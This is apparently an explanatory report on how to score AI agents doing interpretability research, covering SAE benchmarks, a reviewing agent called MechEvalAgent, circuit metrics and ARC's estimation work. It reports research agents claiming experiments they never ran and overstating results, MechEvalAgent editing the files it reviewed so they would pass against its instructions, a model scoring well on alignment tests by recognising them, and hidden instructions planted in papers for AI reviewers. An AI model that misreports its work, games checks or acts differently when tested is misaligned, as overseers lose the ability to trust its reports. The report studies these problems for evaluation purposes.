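*SAEScientist-Bench* is a September 2026 test in which agents look for the SAE feature that best matches a concept. It avoids some of these problems because the evaluator can test a feature directly. Tan and colleagues set 20 tasks covering 17 concepts, including languages, job adverts, tax filing and cats. The overall score is the average of three other scores.

The rank score measures how prominent the feature is when the model reads texts that contain the concept. Let $r_f$ be the feature's average position when all the features in the dictionary are ordered by how active they are, and let $r_e$ be the same for the expert's feature:

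$$\text{Rank} = 100\times\frac{2r_e}{r_f+r_e}$$

An equally prominent feature scores 100, and a more prominent one can score up to 200. The activation score measures how well the feature separates texts with the concept from other texts, including deliberately confusing ones such as an English text about Portuguese grammar:

$$\text{Activation} = 100\times\max(0,\ 2\,\text{AUROC}-1)$$

Guessing scores 0 and perfect separation scores 100. For the steering score, GPT-4o rates from 0 to 4 how much of the concept appears in the model's replies. $T_f$ is the average rating when the evaluator steers with the feature, $T_0$ the rating without steering, and $T_r$ the rating when it steers in a random direction:

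$$\text{Steering} = 100\times\max\left(0,\ \frac{T_f-\max(T_0,T_r)}{4}\right)$$

Tan and colleagues tested ten agents, three times on each task. These are the expert's scores and those of four agents:

| | Overall | Rank | Activation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 85.56 | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.41 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 |
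| Grok 4.6 | 62.93 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.28 | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 |

Kimi K3 had the best overall score and Grok 4.6 had the best steering score. The expert score of 85.56 depends a lot on how Tan and colleagues chose the expert's features, so reaching it would not necessarily mean that agents match experts.

For cats, the expert used a feature that a public website already recommended for steering. For most other concepts, the expert searched for candidate features with a dozen texts and then checked them on 20 more. Those 20 texts later became the benchmark's test set, which the agents never saw. The expert's activation score of 98.92 is therefore partly a result of choosing features on the test data. The expert's rank score is 100 by definition.

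The Portuguese task shows how much the result can depend on the reference. In one run, Sol found a feature that perfectly separated Portuguese from everything else and scored 88.75 for steering, against 85.00 for the expert's feature. When asked for a four-line poem, the model wrote four lines of Portuguese when steered with Sol's feature and six with the expert's. Sol's feature would therefore have been the better choice for making the model write Portuguese. But it was only weakly active, with an average position of 643rd against 13th for the expert's. This gave it a rank score of 3.97 and lowered its overall score to 64.24, compared with 95.00 for the expert's.

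On property listings, the expert's feature had a steering score of about 39, while two features that agents chose scored 90 and 94. The agents' lead is more doubtful here because the score doesn't penalize incoherent or broken replies, which made up 32.5% of the replies steered with one of these features and 52.5% with the other.

However, the scoring explains only part of the expert's lead. On 13 of the tasks, every agent chose a different feature from the expert's at least once. Steering with these alternatives scored only about 10 to 20 on average, so departing from the expert's choice seems to have been a mistake in most cases.

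Agents were also inconsistent, choosing the same feature in all three runs on only 20% to 55% of tasks. Counting only the best run on each task would raise Grok's steering score from 31.47 to 46.00, so agents often found a better feature in one run than in another but had no steering test to identify it.

A single expert can't show how much experts differ. A score of 65.82 might be within the normal range for people if experts choosing features independently would often disagree, but the gap is real if they would nearly always agree. Tan and colleagues suggest adding more reference features. Reporting the activation and steering scores separately would also help, since neither depends on the expert's feature.

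A reviewer who isn't an expert can sometimes tell good work from bad by comparing an agent's conclusion with the agent's own measurements. On the Portuguese task, Claude Opus 5 sensibly tested its candidate feature on the same passage in Portuguese, Spanish and English. The feature was more active on the English version (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81), but Claude submitted it anyway. On the cat task, Claude rejected a feature because it also responded to "copycat" and "catalytic converter".

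### Having another model review the work

In his November 2025 talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan argued that the bottleneck had moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting what they produce. He and his colleagues were building a reviewing agent, MechEvalAgent, to help with this.

*MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025) reports that research agents in early trials sometimes described experiments they never ran. Some claimed to have done ablation studies, which remove a component to see what changes, when their code contained none. Others claimed to have confirmed a cause with checks that couldn't do so. In an experiment on indirect object identification (IOI), one agent's "validation" only checked whether a component was on a list the agent had been given. Someone who read only the report would have had no reason to suspect these problems.

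MechEvalAgent therefore reads the code and data, and reruns the experiments. It uses Claude Code to answer a checklist of yes-or-no questions in three areas:

- Coherence: does the code do what the plan and report describe, and do the results support the conclusions?
- Reproducibility: does the code run, and does a fresh agent that hasn't seen the report get the same results?
- Generalisability: does the finding hold for another model, new data or a related task?

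In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tested an evaluator on 30 interpretability projects. Ten were attempts by agents to replicate published results, ten were investigations by agents of open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm, and ten were written by humans. Over 90% of the projects failed at least one check for reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one for coherence. Many of these failures were minor, such as missing packages, but others undermined the conclusions.

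One agent tested its version of the IOI circuit by running the circuit without the rest of the model. The circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning it slightly favored the wrong name. The agent still concluded in its report that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published result. In a project on how models handle unanswerable questions, removing the supposedly important circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. Another agent calculated a score of 0.66 from the first 20 examples without mentioning that it had left out the rest. The score on the full dataset was 0.72.

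The system agreed with human reviewers far more often when it could run the code. The full version agreed on more than 80% of checks, while two limited versions averaged about 45%. One of these read only the report, and the other could read the code but not run it. Both also failed too many projects. A judge model that grades only write-ups would probably be a poor guide for research agents, even before any agent learned to write for higher grades. Some human authors have already hidden instructions in their papers to get better marks from AI reviewers.

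### Who evaluates the evaluator?

In his talk, Chenhao Tan said the team didn't know how to evaluate MechEvalAgent. By February 2026, they had compared it with human reviewers, who found 87 failures in the 30 projects. MechEvalAgent found 67 of those and reported 51 that the reviewers had not. It usually took less than half an hour on an agent's project and about an hour on a human's, while the reviewers took 2.2 hours on average.

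The 51 extra failures are harder to interpret. MechEvalAgent reviewed every project three times and counted a check as passed only if it passed all three times, while each project had only one human review. Three reviews will find more real problems than one, but will also produce more false alarms. The human reviewers rated MechEvalAgent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5, so they apparently thought most of its complaints were fair. But the three reviewers also co-wrote the paper, and independent reviewers might have given lower ratings.

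Some disagreements were about the checklist. When an agent had copied a block of code several times to run it on different inputs, MechEvalAgent marked the code as redundant and the humans didn't. When checking generalisability, MechEvalAgent sometimes tested only whether the early layers of another model played a similar role, which the humans considered too shallow.

The human reviews were not a reliable answer key either. One reviewer criticised an agent for switching to a different model without a reason, but the code showed that it had switched only after the first model failed to load. In another project, MechEvalAgent missed that a figure presented as an average across tasks came from a single task, and a human noticed it. If human reviewers and MechEvalAgent make different mistakes, using both is better than using either alone. But their agreement rate doesn't measure how often both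 are wrong.

In some early runs, MechEvalAgent also cheated by editing the files it was reviewing so that they would pass, although its instructions prohibited this. The team restricted its access to the files, tightened the instructions and had a separate agent check the replication results. These changes nearly solved the problem, but such cheating would be a serious weakness in an evaluator that ran thousands of times without supervision.

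Planting errors in research projects would test a reviewing agent better than measuring its agreement with people. Researchers could take a sound project, remove an experiment that the report describes or reverse the sign of a result, and count how often the agent notices. They could also leave some projects unchanged to measure false alarms. This wouldn't show whether the agent recognises a dull question or an overstated conclusion, and Bai and colleagues would leave judgments about novelty and importance to people. They also accept that passing MechEvalAgent's checks doesn't guarantee good research. An agent could satisfy every item on the checklist with a careful experiment that taught nobody anything, so for now the checks are better used to screen out bad work than as a goal for research agents.

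### Swapping attention heads

Intrinsic metrics work without an answer key or a reviewer. One example is the head-swapping test that Haklay and colleagues propose for groupings of attention heads.

An attention head has two parts that researchers can swap separately. One, the KQ circuit, determines which words the head attends to, and the other, the OV circuit, determines what information it passes on from them. Haklay and colleagues swapped each part between every pair of heads and measured how much the model's next-word predictions changed on 40 examples. The distance between two heads is

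$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ. The silhouette score then compares $a$, a head's average distance from the others in its own group, with $b$, its average distance from the nearest other group:

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

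If $a$ is 0.1 and $b$ is 0.4, the head scores 0.75. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The grouping's score is the average over all heads.

Haklay and colleagues tested this on five of the six tasks. (In Greater-Than, the attention heads all belong to one group, which leaves nothing to compare.)

| Task | Random grouping | Published grouping | Agent's average | Correlation with agreement |
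|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | 0.38 |

The last column is the Kendall correlation between a grouping's silhouette score and how well it matched the published grouping. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.74 means the two measures put about 87% of pairs in the same order, and 0.32 means about 66%. The published groupings always scored higher than random ones, but the silhouette score is much less reliable for choosing between two plausible groupings.

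The metric also can't show who is right when the agent and the researchers disagree. On the acronyms task, the agent's best grouping scored 0.30, almost twice the score of the published grouping. The agent may have improved on the researchers' analysis, or the metric may be wrong about these eight heads. Two heads that barely affect the predictions would also look interchangeable, even if they do different things.

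Haklay and colleagues present the metric as a proof of concept and suggest using it to choose among several runs of an agent. It would be a bad target for hill-climbing because the score doesn't depend on the content of the explanations. An agent could describe the name movers as punctuation detectors and get the same score. If it could run the swap test itself, it could sort the heads by their measured distances and score well without knowing what any of them do.

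### Labels that also fit random networks

The usual intrinsic metric for SAE features does depend on the explanation. A language model writes a label for each feature, such as "units of measurement", and a judge model uses the label to predict when the feature is active. In a version called detection, the judge decides which texts activate the feature. In another, called fuzzing, each text has some words highlighted, and the judge decides whether those words activated the feature.

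In January 2025, Heap and colleagues tested whether these scores can distinguish a trained language model from a random one. They used Pythia models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and made random versions by replacing the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The random versions can't predict text at all. They trained SAEs on both kinds of model, sampled 100 features from each SAE, and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write and test the labels.

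On the largest model, the fuzzing scores for trained and random versions overlapped. The trained models had a clearer lead at the smallest sizes, and in 2023 Bricken and colleagues found that a similar score separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones. The fuzzing score did fall almost to chance in a control where Heap and colleagues gave the trained model fresh noise in place of each word, so that the same word looked different every time.

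A random network can score well because it preserves information about its input. Suppose that the activations for each word are a mixture of a few features, $x = Dz + \text{noise}$, where the columns of $D$ are the features' directions and most of the strengths in $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\cdot\text{noise}$$

The features have new directions, but the same few are active for each word, so an SAE can still find them. Many of these features would respond to a single word, so they would be very easy to label. Real networks have more than one layer of multiplication, but in small experiments Heap and colleagues found that random non-linear layers may even make the activations sparser. They did not determine how much each effect contributes.

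The features themselves differed between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. In random models, features in later layers still responded to only one or a few words. The label score didn't capture this difference, so similar scores don't mean that the SAEs found nothing more in trained models, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that they do.

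Measuring abstractness would help tell a trained language model from a random one, but it wouldn't show that the SAE had learned much. When Korznikov and colleagues kept parts of the SAE random and used a trained language model, some of the features still captured abstract concepts. An evaluator for SAEs therefore needs two controls. A random language model shows how much of a score comes from the text and the network's design, and a partly random SAE shows what score is possible without fully training the SAE.

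*Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) addresses a different weakness, that a low score may be caused by a bad label rather than by the feature. Its method leaves out the label and shows the judge five short texts. The feature is active in four of them, and the judge has to find the fifth, the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. People succeeded 64% of the time on 105 features, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for these features had a correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. On a smaller set, two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, so a good judge model can stand in for a person on this task. Llama 3.1 8B is too weak to do so, since it found the intruder only 27% of the time.

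The same experiments suggest that the choice of label test matters. Fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the human intruder scores, but detection scores had a correlation of only 0.48. An agent that used detection to choose between SAEs would often disagree with people about which features make sense.

But finding intruders probably wouldn't solve the problem with random networks. If a feature in a random network responds only to the word "cat", four of the texts will have "cat" highlighted and the fifth won't, so a person would find the intruder as easily as a judge model. Even a score that agrees very closely with human judgment may therefore not show that the feature reflects anything the model learned.

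A label that predicts when a feature is active correctly describes when it is active, even in a random network. But it is a mistake to treat a high average label score as evidence that the SAE has found how the model works. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with randomised models, which would catch this mistake in a finished result. These comparisons would be less reliable as part of an agent's target, because an agent rewarded for the gap between trained and random models could widen it by designing SAEs that do badly on random ones. Even a label that passes all these tests only predicts when a feature is active. To find out what the model uses the feature for, researchers have to change the feature and see what happens.

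## Scores for complete understanding

Changing one feature can show what a model uses that feature for, but ambitious mechanistic interpretability aims to explain fully how a network works. Nobody has a precise definition of full understanding, but supporters of this aim think good ways to score it already exist. They think the problem is that current methods score badly.

They want a full account for two main reasons. First, very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. An honest model and a scheming one might answer every test question alike, and researchers could then tell them apart only by their internals. Second, future AI systems will probably differ a lot from current ones, and researchers who know why an alignment method works can better judge whether it will work on a new system.

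Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe the Google DeepMind interpretability team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving safety problems directly and checking progress with experiments. Supporters of ambitious reverse-engineering reply that their work can have regular feedback too, and propose two families of metrics, one for features and one for circuits.

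### Replacing activations with predictions

The metrics for features test whether a written explanation can stand in for the feature itself:

1. A person or a model writes an explanation of when a feature is active and how strongly.
2. A second model reads the explanation and some text, and predicts the feature's strength at each word.
3. The evaluator runs the original network on the text but overwrites the feature's real strengths with the predicted ones.
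4. The evaluator measures how much performance the network loses.

To put this on a scale, the evaluator can also measure performance with the feature fixed at its average strength, which removes the information it carries:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{predicted} - \text{fixed}}{\text{original} - \text{fixed}}$$

Suppose a small model closes lists in Python. One feature has a strength of 1 in a flat list and 2 in a nested list, and the model writes two closing brackets if the strength is above 1.5 and one otherwise. Half of the test prompts contain nested lists, so the feature's average strength is 1.5. Fixing the feature at this average makes the model write one bracket every time, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

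Suppose the explanation is "active inside lists", and the second model predicts a strength of 1 for every prompt. Accuracy is again 50%, so the explanation scores 0. If a better explanation, "counts the brackets that are still open", leads the second model to miscount on only 10% of prompts, accuracy is 90% and the score is 0.8. The first explanation would do well on the detection test for SAE labels, because the feature is active inside lists. It scores 0 here because it leaves out the part of the feature that the model uses.

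### Testing what a circuit does

The simplest test of a circuit is to ablate components by fixing their activations at an average value. If the circuit is sufficient, the model still does the task when everything outside the circuit is ablated. If it is necessary, the model fails when only the circuit is ablated.

Suppose a model closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark 98% of the time. It is right 96% of the time when only the proposed circuit is running, and 52% of the time when only that circuit is removed. Guessing would give 50%, so the circuit seems both sufficient and necessary. If accuracy had been 90% without the circuit, some other part of the model would also have been able to choose the right mark.

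However, like the head-swapping test, ablation doesn't test the description of the circuit. In 2022, Chan and colleagues introduced causal scrubbing, which does. Researchers first have to state which differences between inputs each component ignores. The evaluator then replaces each component's activation with its activation on another input, chosen at random from those that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right.

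In the string example, the hypothesis might be that one component records only whether the string opened with a single or a double quotation mark. The evaluator can then replace this component's activation with its activation on any other prompt that has the same opening mark. Components outside the circuit get activations from prompts with either mark. If accuracy stays at 98%, the hypothesis passes. But if the component also records apostrophes, as in "don't", some swaps will give it the wrong information, and accuracy might fall to 86%. That would preserve 36 of the 48 percentage points above guessing, for a score of 0.75.

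A hypothesis can also pass because it rules out very little. Under the hypothesis that every component depends on every detail of the input, the evaluator can swap activations only between identical inputs, so performance can't fall. An agent that maximised the causal scrubbing score alone would probably find this solution quickly, so the score also has to reward simple hypotheses.

### When every method scores zero

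The strictest version of these tests would cover a whole network on ordinary text. Supporters of the ambitious aim say every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics they can think of. One likely reason is that errors compound. If replacing the activations in one layer preserved 90% of the remaining performance, replacing them in 50 layers would preserve about 0.5%. Real errors may compound faster, because the explanations for later layers describe how features behave on normal activations, which the earlier replacements have already changed.

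Supporters find the zeros partly encouraging, since they show that there is still room to improve on the available metrics. But an agent can't hill-climb when every attempt scores zero. Weak agents had the same problem on FIND's numeric functions.

The proposed solution is a series of increasingly strict tests. Researchers start with a weaker test on which methods differ, improve the methods until the test no longer separates them, and then move to a stricter one. They can weaken a test by using a single task instead of all text, ablating components instead of scrubbing them, or studying a network trained to be easy to understand.

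Human researchers have little incentive to move to stricter tests, because the results take more work and may look no more impressive than earlier results on easier tests. Supporters of stricter tests want the field to give more credit for rigour. The incentive problem should be smaller with agents, because whoever runs them can change the score. But someone still has to decide when to change it, and the method that scores best on one test may not be a good starting point for the next.

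### Circuits in sparse networks

The clearest progress on the ladder comes from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

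They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform it to a fixed standard. The main interpretability score was the number of connections in the circuit, averaged over the tasks. Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models of the same overall ability.

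The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes, each a single neuron or channel, and 9 connections. One neuron detects both single and double quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The original IOI circuit is much larger, with more than two dozen whole attention heads of 64 channels each, but it comes from a model that was not trained to be simple.

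Gao and colleagues used mean ablation, fixing each removed node at its average over all the training data. This is stricter than using its average on the task. If every task prompt contains an open string, a node's average on those prompts still carries the information that a string is open, so the circuit doesn't have to supply it. The researchers also removed the circuits while keeping the rest of the model, and this severely damaged performance. They consider mean ablation imperfect and think full confidence will require some form of causal scrubbing.

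The explanation of a second circuit also predicted mistakes the model would make. This circuit counts brackets by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The average should shrink as a list gets longer, so the model should treat a very long nested list as flat. The full model did start to close such lists wrongly, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correct predictions about new inputs are good evidence that an explanation is right, and an evaluator could score them automatically.

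The number of connections is a less convincing target for an agent. The bracket circuit needs only 7 nodes and 4 connections partly because one channel stores the nesting depth in its exact strength. An agent could shrink circuits further by packing more information into each strength, but this would make them harder to understand. People also spent about a day interpreting each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they seemed simple, and removed some leftover nodes by hand.

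A follow-up from July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights instead of selected circuits. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of dense models. Examining single weights is closer to testing a whole network, since a researcher can't improve the result by picking a convenient task.

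Sparse models still take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match frontier models. Gao and colleagues have also tried linking a sparse model to an existing dense one, so that changing a feature in the sparse model has the matching effect in the dense one. This worked on a task involving quotation marks and less well on a second task. It is not yet known whether it would work for something like deception.

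### Predicting a network's average output

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, scores full understanding differently. It judges an explanation by whether it helps an algorithm predict what a network will do on average, even if people can't read the explanation.

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how understanding the network could do better. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a report is then $10^{-18}$, and estimating it by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Someone who knew the structure could estimate the probability of each condition separately, with about a million runs each, and multiply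 the results.

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that an estimate based on a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling. If the algorithm may use about as much computing as $n$ runs of the network, its estimate should satisfy

$$(\text{estimate} - \text{true average})^2 \le \frac{\text{variance of the output}}{n}$$

The right-hand side is the expected squared error of an estimate from $n$ random samples. For a network that outputs 1 on half of its inputs and 0 on the rest, the variance is 0.25. With 100 runs, sampling has an expected squared error of 0.0025, or a typical error of 5 percentage points. An estimate off by 2 points after the same amount of computing would be clearly better than sampling.

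The explanation can't be much longer than the list of the network's weights. It also has to help answer many randomly chosen questions about the network, because otherwise it could just contain the answer to one. The estimate must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it follows from the network's structure. For example, if the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs, a mechanistic algorithm can't use that alone to estimate that the network usually outputs 1.

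ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the talk *Low probability estimation* presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. Much of the principle's appeal for an evaluator is that accuracy and compute are easy to measure without a judge model. But the evaluator needs to know the true average, which usually means running the network a very large number of times. It can therefore check estimates only for events common enough to sample, while ARC most wants to estimate events that are too rare to sample.

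### Charging an explanation for its length

ARC proposed another score in 2024, called surprise accounting. It adds the length of an explanation to the surprise that remains once someone has the explanation, with both measured in bits:

$$\text{total} = \text{length of the explanation} + \text{remaining surprise}$$

An outcome to which the explanation gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a certain outcome costs nothing and a coin flip costs 1 bit. Suppose a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. Without an explanation, each correct answer looks like a lucky coin flip, and the total is 1,000 bits. Here are three invented explanations:

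| Explanation | Length | Probability given to each correct answer | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vague hint | 20 bits | 60% | 737 bits | 757 bits |
| An account of the algorithm | 200 bits | 99% | 14.5 bits | 214.5 bits |
| A list of all the answers | 1,000 bits | 100% | 0 bits | 1,000 bits |

The account of the algorithm has by far the lowest total. The list of answers does no better than no explanation, so this score would penalise the giant lookup table that could be used to exploit the 2025 proposal's downstream reward. It would also penalise the empty hypothesis that passes causal scrubbing, if spelling out every dependence took many bits.

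To use this as an evaluator, researchers would need a fixed language for explanations, so that everyone measures length the same way, and a rule for turning an explanation into probabilities. Neither exists for explanations of large networks. The cap on explanation length in the matching sampling principle serves part of the same purpose and is easier to apply.

### A contest for estimates

ARC has made the most progress on untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) presents a method for estimating the average output of a network with random weights without running it. For wide networks, the method is more accurate than sampling. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) presents methods that are competitive with sampling on several other random problems, such as estimating the share of possible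 solutions that satisfy a random logical formula. These problems have no learned parameters, so they don't test whether anyone can explain what a network has learned.

ARC then turned the random-network problem into a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* gives "hill-climbing on well-defined metrics" as one of the attractions, and encourages contestants to use language models. An entry receives a network's weights and a computing budget, and has to estimate the average output of each neuron in the last layer. Its score, as AIcrowd defines it, is

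$$\text{score} = \text{mean squared error} \times \max\left(0.5,\ \frac{\text{computing used}}{\text{budget}}\right)$$

Lower scores are better. Halving the compute at the same error halves the score, but using less than half the budget doesn't lower it further. The final ranking uses new networks to discourage entries that fit one set too closely.

In Phase 1, on networks 32 layers deep, variations of sampling tended to do best, although ARC had expected mechanistic methods to win. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the methods that contestants published, explains why. The main mechanistic approach tracks the average and spread of the activations from layer to layer, and the small errors it makes in each layer accumulate. More computing didn't get its score below about $9 \times 10^{-7}$, while the best published entry, which ran each network on 66,048 carefully chosen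 inputs, reached about $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$.

The leaders did much better still, but they published nothing. Other researchers therefore learned very little from the low scores, even though the contest had produced the kind of progress that its metric measures.

For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* says this was to make methods like ARC's more competitive. The organisers also banned computation that the official counter couldn't measure and cut daily submissions from 50 to 10 per team. ARC awards a separate prize, at its own discretion, for the best algorithmic contribution. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* give less weight to methods that rely heavily on sampling, fine-tuned constants or opaque code optimised by a language model. The automatic score measures accuracy,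 but people still have to judge whether a method is what ARC was looking for.

### The search for a fully formal score

ARC hoped to remove that human judgement. Sampling's squared error after $n$ runs is proportional to $1/n$, and the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ grows without limit. An estimator whose squared errors have a finite sum must therefore beat sampling by at least a small margin in the long run. ARC conjectured that a mechanistic estimator with this property always exists. If so, an agent might have found mechanistic estimators just by searching for ones whose squared errors have a finite sum, which is a purely mathematical target.

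*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 4 December 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a closely related conjecture, which makes the main one very likely false. The score had another flaw, because an agent could have met the target without explaining anything. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which run a network on evenly spread inputs instead of random ones, often beat sampling in the same way without being mechanistic.

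Hilton and colleagues still sometimes give AI systems this property as a helpful proxy, and they have found several mechanistic estimators that have it. They see the result as only a small setback for the matching sampling principle, but a larger one for the hope of a simple formal score. They now think that spending about a person-year on the work was a strategic mistake, because it was predictable that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. ARC has since put more effort into concepts, writing and infrastructure.

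### ARC's odds

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026), the organisation's returning executive director, set out two bets behind its plan. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding an explanation for a network's behaviour isn't much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. If the second bet is right, gradient descent could find the explanations, much as it finds the weights.

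He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He estimates that its work over the next few years would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

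ARC also plans to automate its own research as quickly as possible. Christiano advertised for an automation lead to build tools, organise the use of AI and get access to models and computing power. The counterexample suggests that AI can already do the formal part of this research. Deciding which formal problem is worth solving is harder to hand over to AI, and ARC thinks it made its own mistake in that decision.

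Explaining random networks is a long way from explaining frontier models. ARC can't yet explain the networks in AlgZoo, a collection of tiny models trained on simple algorithmic tasks, including one model with 432 parameters. Christiano says that explaining them would be a huge milestone, and doubts that any other interpretability method can do it by ARC's standard. AlgZoo is another strict test that every method fails, but random networks give ARC an easier test on which methods get different scores.

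### Explanations that nobody can read

Sceptics doubt that people could ever fully understand a large network. The world is detailed, a capable model contains much of that detail, and no person could hold it all. Supporters could ask only that a person be able to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. But to answer confidently, that person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the network that might change the answer. Networks also contain components that work against the correct output, and others that compensate when researchers remove something, so a convincing local explanation can easily be wrong. If supporters settle for explanations that are more reliable than today's, sceptics see little difference between that goal and the pragmatic approach.

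This is a good argument against promising complete human understanding. It is a weaker argument against the ladder of metrics, because a stricter test can still identify a better explanation even if nobody expects a perfect one.

ARC avoids the problem by not requiring that humans understand its explanations, which could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. When a commenter asked what this would mean for a chess program, Christiano answered that the explanation should predict how often the program wins from a given position, using less computing than playing the games would take. A reader wouldn't learn the rules of chess from it. It also wouldn't contain a statement that the program had stopped trying to win, but its estimate of the program's chances would fall in games where that happened.

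He imagines using the same approach for safety. An operator could ask how likely an investigation of some incident would be to uncover something terrible, and the estimate should rise sharply if the model starts trying to take over. He acknowledges that this could fail, because a capable model might take over in a way that no investigation would reveal.

Whether such an explanation counts as understanding depends on what people need it for. If they can specify the bad outcome, an accurate estimate of its probability would be very useful even if nobody could read the reasoning behind it, so a high score would be worth having. But the estimator gives probabilities only for outcomes that someone thinks to specify, so it couldn't reveal an unsuspected flaw the way the readable SAE feature for question marks did.

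## The objection that measurement steers the field

A research field that relies on scores may have a blind spot like that of ARC's estimator. If researchers and agents mostly work on problems with evaluators, they could neglect the problems that nobody has managed to score. Critics who raise this worry may be making any of four claims:

- Researchers and agents overfit the score, so it rises without the progress it should measure.
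- Researchers choose questions because they can score the answers.
- Exploratory work loses people and money.
- Results improve while nobody understands them.

Each of these four problems can occur without the others. A valid score could still draw people away from a better question, and a method could perform as well as its score indicates while nobody knows why it works. Better test sets would reduce overfitting but would do little about the other three.

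### Overfitting the score

Overfitting does lasting damage only if the score tracks the goal imperfectly, someone optimises it hard, and nobody notices when improving the score no longer advances the goal. The work on SAEs showed that many interpretability scores are imperfect, and agents optimise hard enough to game them. It is unclear whether anyone would notice.

The history of machine learning is fairly reassuring. For almost a decade, researchers compared image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled pictures, so they had plenty of opportunity to overfit. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets by closely following the original procedures, and ran a wide range of existing classifiers on them. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images. But gains on the old images came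 with larger gains on the new ones, whereas overfitting should have made the gains shrink. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably just slightly harder.

People can evidently reuse a test set for years and still make real progress if the answer key is good. This is less reassuring when a score measures the wrong thing. If an agent hill-climbed on explained variance, measuring its SAEs' explained variance on fresh activations would repeat whatever is wrong with that metric. Agents can also try far more ideas than the ImageNet researchers could.

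Nanda and colleagues, who want interpretability researchers to rely more on proxy tasks, warn about Goodhart's law themselves. They advise researchers to keep asking how a proxy could diverge from the real goal, to test on different data, and to change the proxy when it stops tracking the goal. A supporter of their approach objected in April 2026 that this leaves out the hardest part, knowing when a proxy has stopped tracking the goal. Without a way to detect this, a team could spend months on the wrong target before anyone questioned it.

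Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score on alignment tests, for example, came partly from recognising the tests.

A partial remedy is to keep a second measure that nobody optimises. Suppose an agent raises its main score from 60 to 80 while the second measure rises from 50 to 65. If the main score then reaches 90 and the second measure stays at 65, the last 10 points are suspect. Chen and colleagues did something similar when they tested their agents' methods on unseen benchmarks and in conversations with an AI auditor. But the second measure helps only if it fails in different ways from the first. A second alignment test would not have exposed the problem with Sonnet 4.5 if the model had recognised that test too.

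### Choosing questions that have scores

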